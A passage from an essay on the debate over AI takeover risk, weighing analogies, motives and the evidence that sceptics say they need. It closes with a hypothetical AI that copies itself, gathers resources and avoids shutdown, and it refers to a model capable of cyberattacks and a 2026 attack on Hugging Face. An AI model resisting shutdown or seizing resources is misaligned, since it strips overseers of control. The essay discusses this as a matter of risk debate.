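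Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and policy, collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI Is Like…*. He warned that an analogy can shape law and policy without anyone checking whether it fits. A government that thinks of AI as a weapon will probably look to arms control, while one that thinks of it as a consumer product will look to safety standards and lawsuits. Likewise, a person who pictures AI as a new species has accepted, before hearing any argument, that it has its own interests and competes with us.

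The forecasters in the 2023 study seem to have started from different comparisons. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after people arrived. The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this part of a deeper difference in outlook, which may be why exchanging arguments about AI did so little to change their views.

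Adding more analogies strengthens the argument less than it might seem to. Advocates choose contests that the more capable side won, and sceptics choose ones it lost, so the number of examples on either side reflects how people looked for them more than anything about AI. The advocates' examples also depend on the same assumption, that an advantage in one kind of contest carries over to a conflict with machines. If that assumption is wrong, all the examples fail, as pathways do when they share a false premise.

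Still, an analogy can be a good reply to the claim that something is impossible. Anyone who says that intelligence never gives one species control over another has to explain humans' control over gorillas. But it is a mistake to use such an example to estimate how often this happens.

### Inconvenient or unproven

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks many people who dismiss the danger are reasoning, without saying so, that the argument would change everything if it were true, that this would be inconvenient, and that since the argument isn't obviously true, it must be false. In his view, few people would say this aloud, so they give poor arguments instead, such as the claim that nothing can destroy humanity because nothing ever has.

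He admits doing the same when he hears that falling sperm counts will soon leave people unable to conceive naturally. He also thinks the habit has often been useful. Fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force, and a more drastic response would have been far worse. But the habit failed in early 2020, when commentators called it speculative to worry that COVID-19 would spread beyond China.

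The theory about sceptics' motives may be accurate for many people, but a sceptic can easily produce a similar one about advocates. Alexander himself suggests one, noting that he learned about AI in his twenties, when people tend to want a crusade. Neither theory shows whether the argument is any good.

Sceptics think the argument persuades few people simply because it is weak. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes this complaint in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, written soon after Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared. He says that in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, Yudkowsky went straight to what a superintelligence would do and never explained how anyone would build one. Newport compares this to lecturing on fences for a cloned *Tyrannosaurus* before anyone has shown that cloning one is possible. He thinks people who had spent years asking what would happen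 if superintelligence arrived began to assume, after ChatGPT, that it would.

One reader, a safety researcher who also doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that the comparison leaves out the most important facts. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the dinosaur, and even the doubters among them thought it might take only 15 years, a lecture on fences would be sensible. People plan further ahead than that for retirement and climate change, without proof of what will happen.

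The reply seems right about planning. Newport's account of the technology is also outdated. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond simple demonstrations, and within a year GPT-6 Astra was capable of the cyberattacks described earlier. But he is right that listeners who doubt there will be a contest deserve an argument that there will be one, and a prediction about who would win doesn't provide it.

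The forecasters' study is evidence against the idea that failing to persuade is a sign of a weak argument. After two months of argument, the sceptics had reassured the worried group hardly more than the worried group had alarmed them. By that test both cases are weak, so it doesn't help identify which side is wrong, although at least one must be badly wrong about the risk.

A better objection is that the argument relies on theory, while sceptics want evidence. Many of them distrust long chains of reasoning about things nobody has seen. One of the worried participants summed up this view by writing that "these types of arguments are often wrong". Adding more pathways won't persuade someone who doubts that intelligence brings power, because every pathway depends on that assumption.

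The sceptics said a demonstration could change their estimates. If evaluators found an AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face came closer to such a demonstration than anything the forecasters had seen in 2023, but breaking into a company's systems is only part of it.
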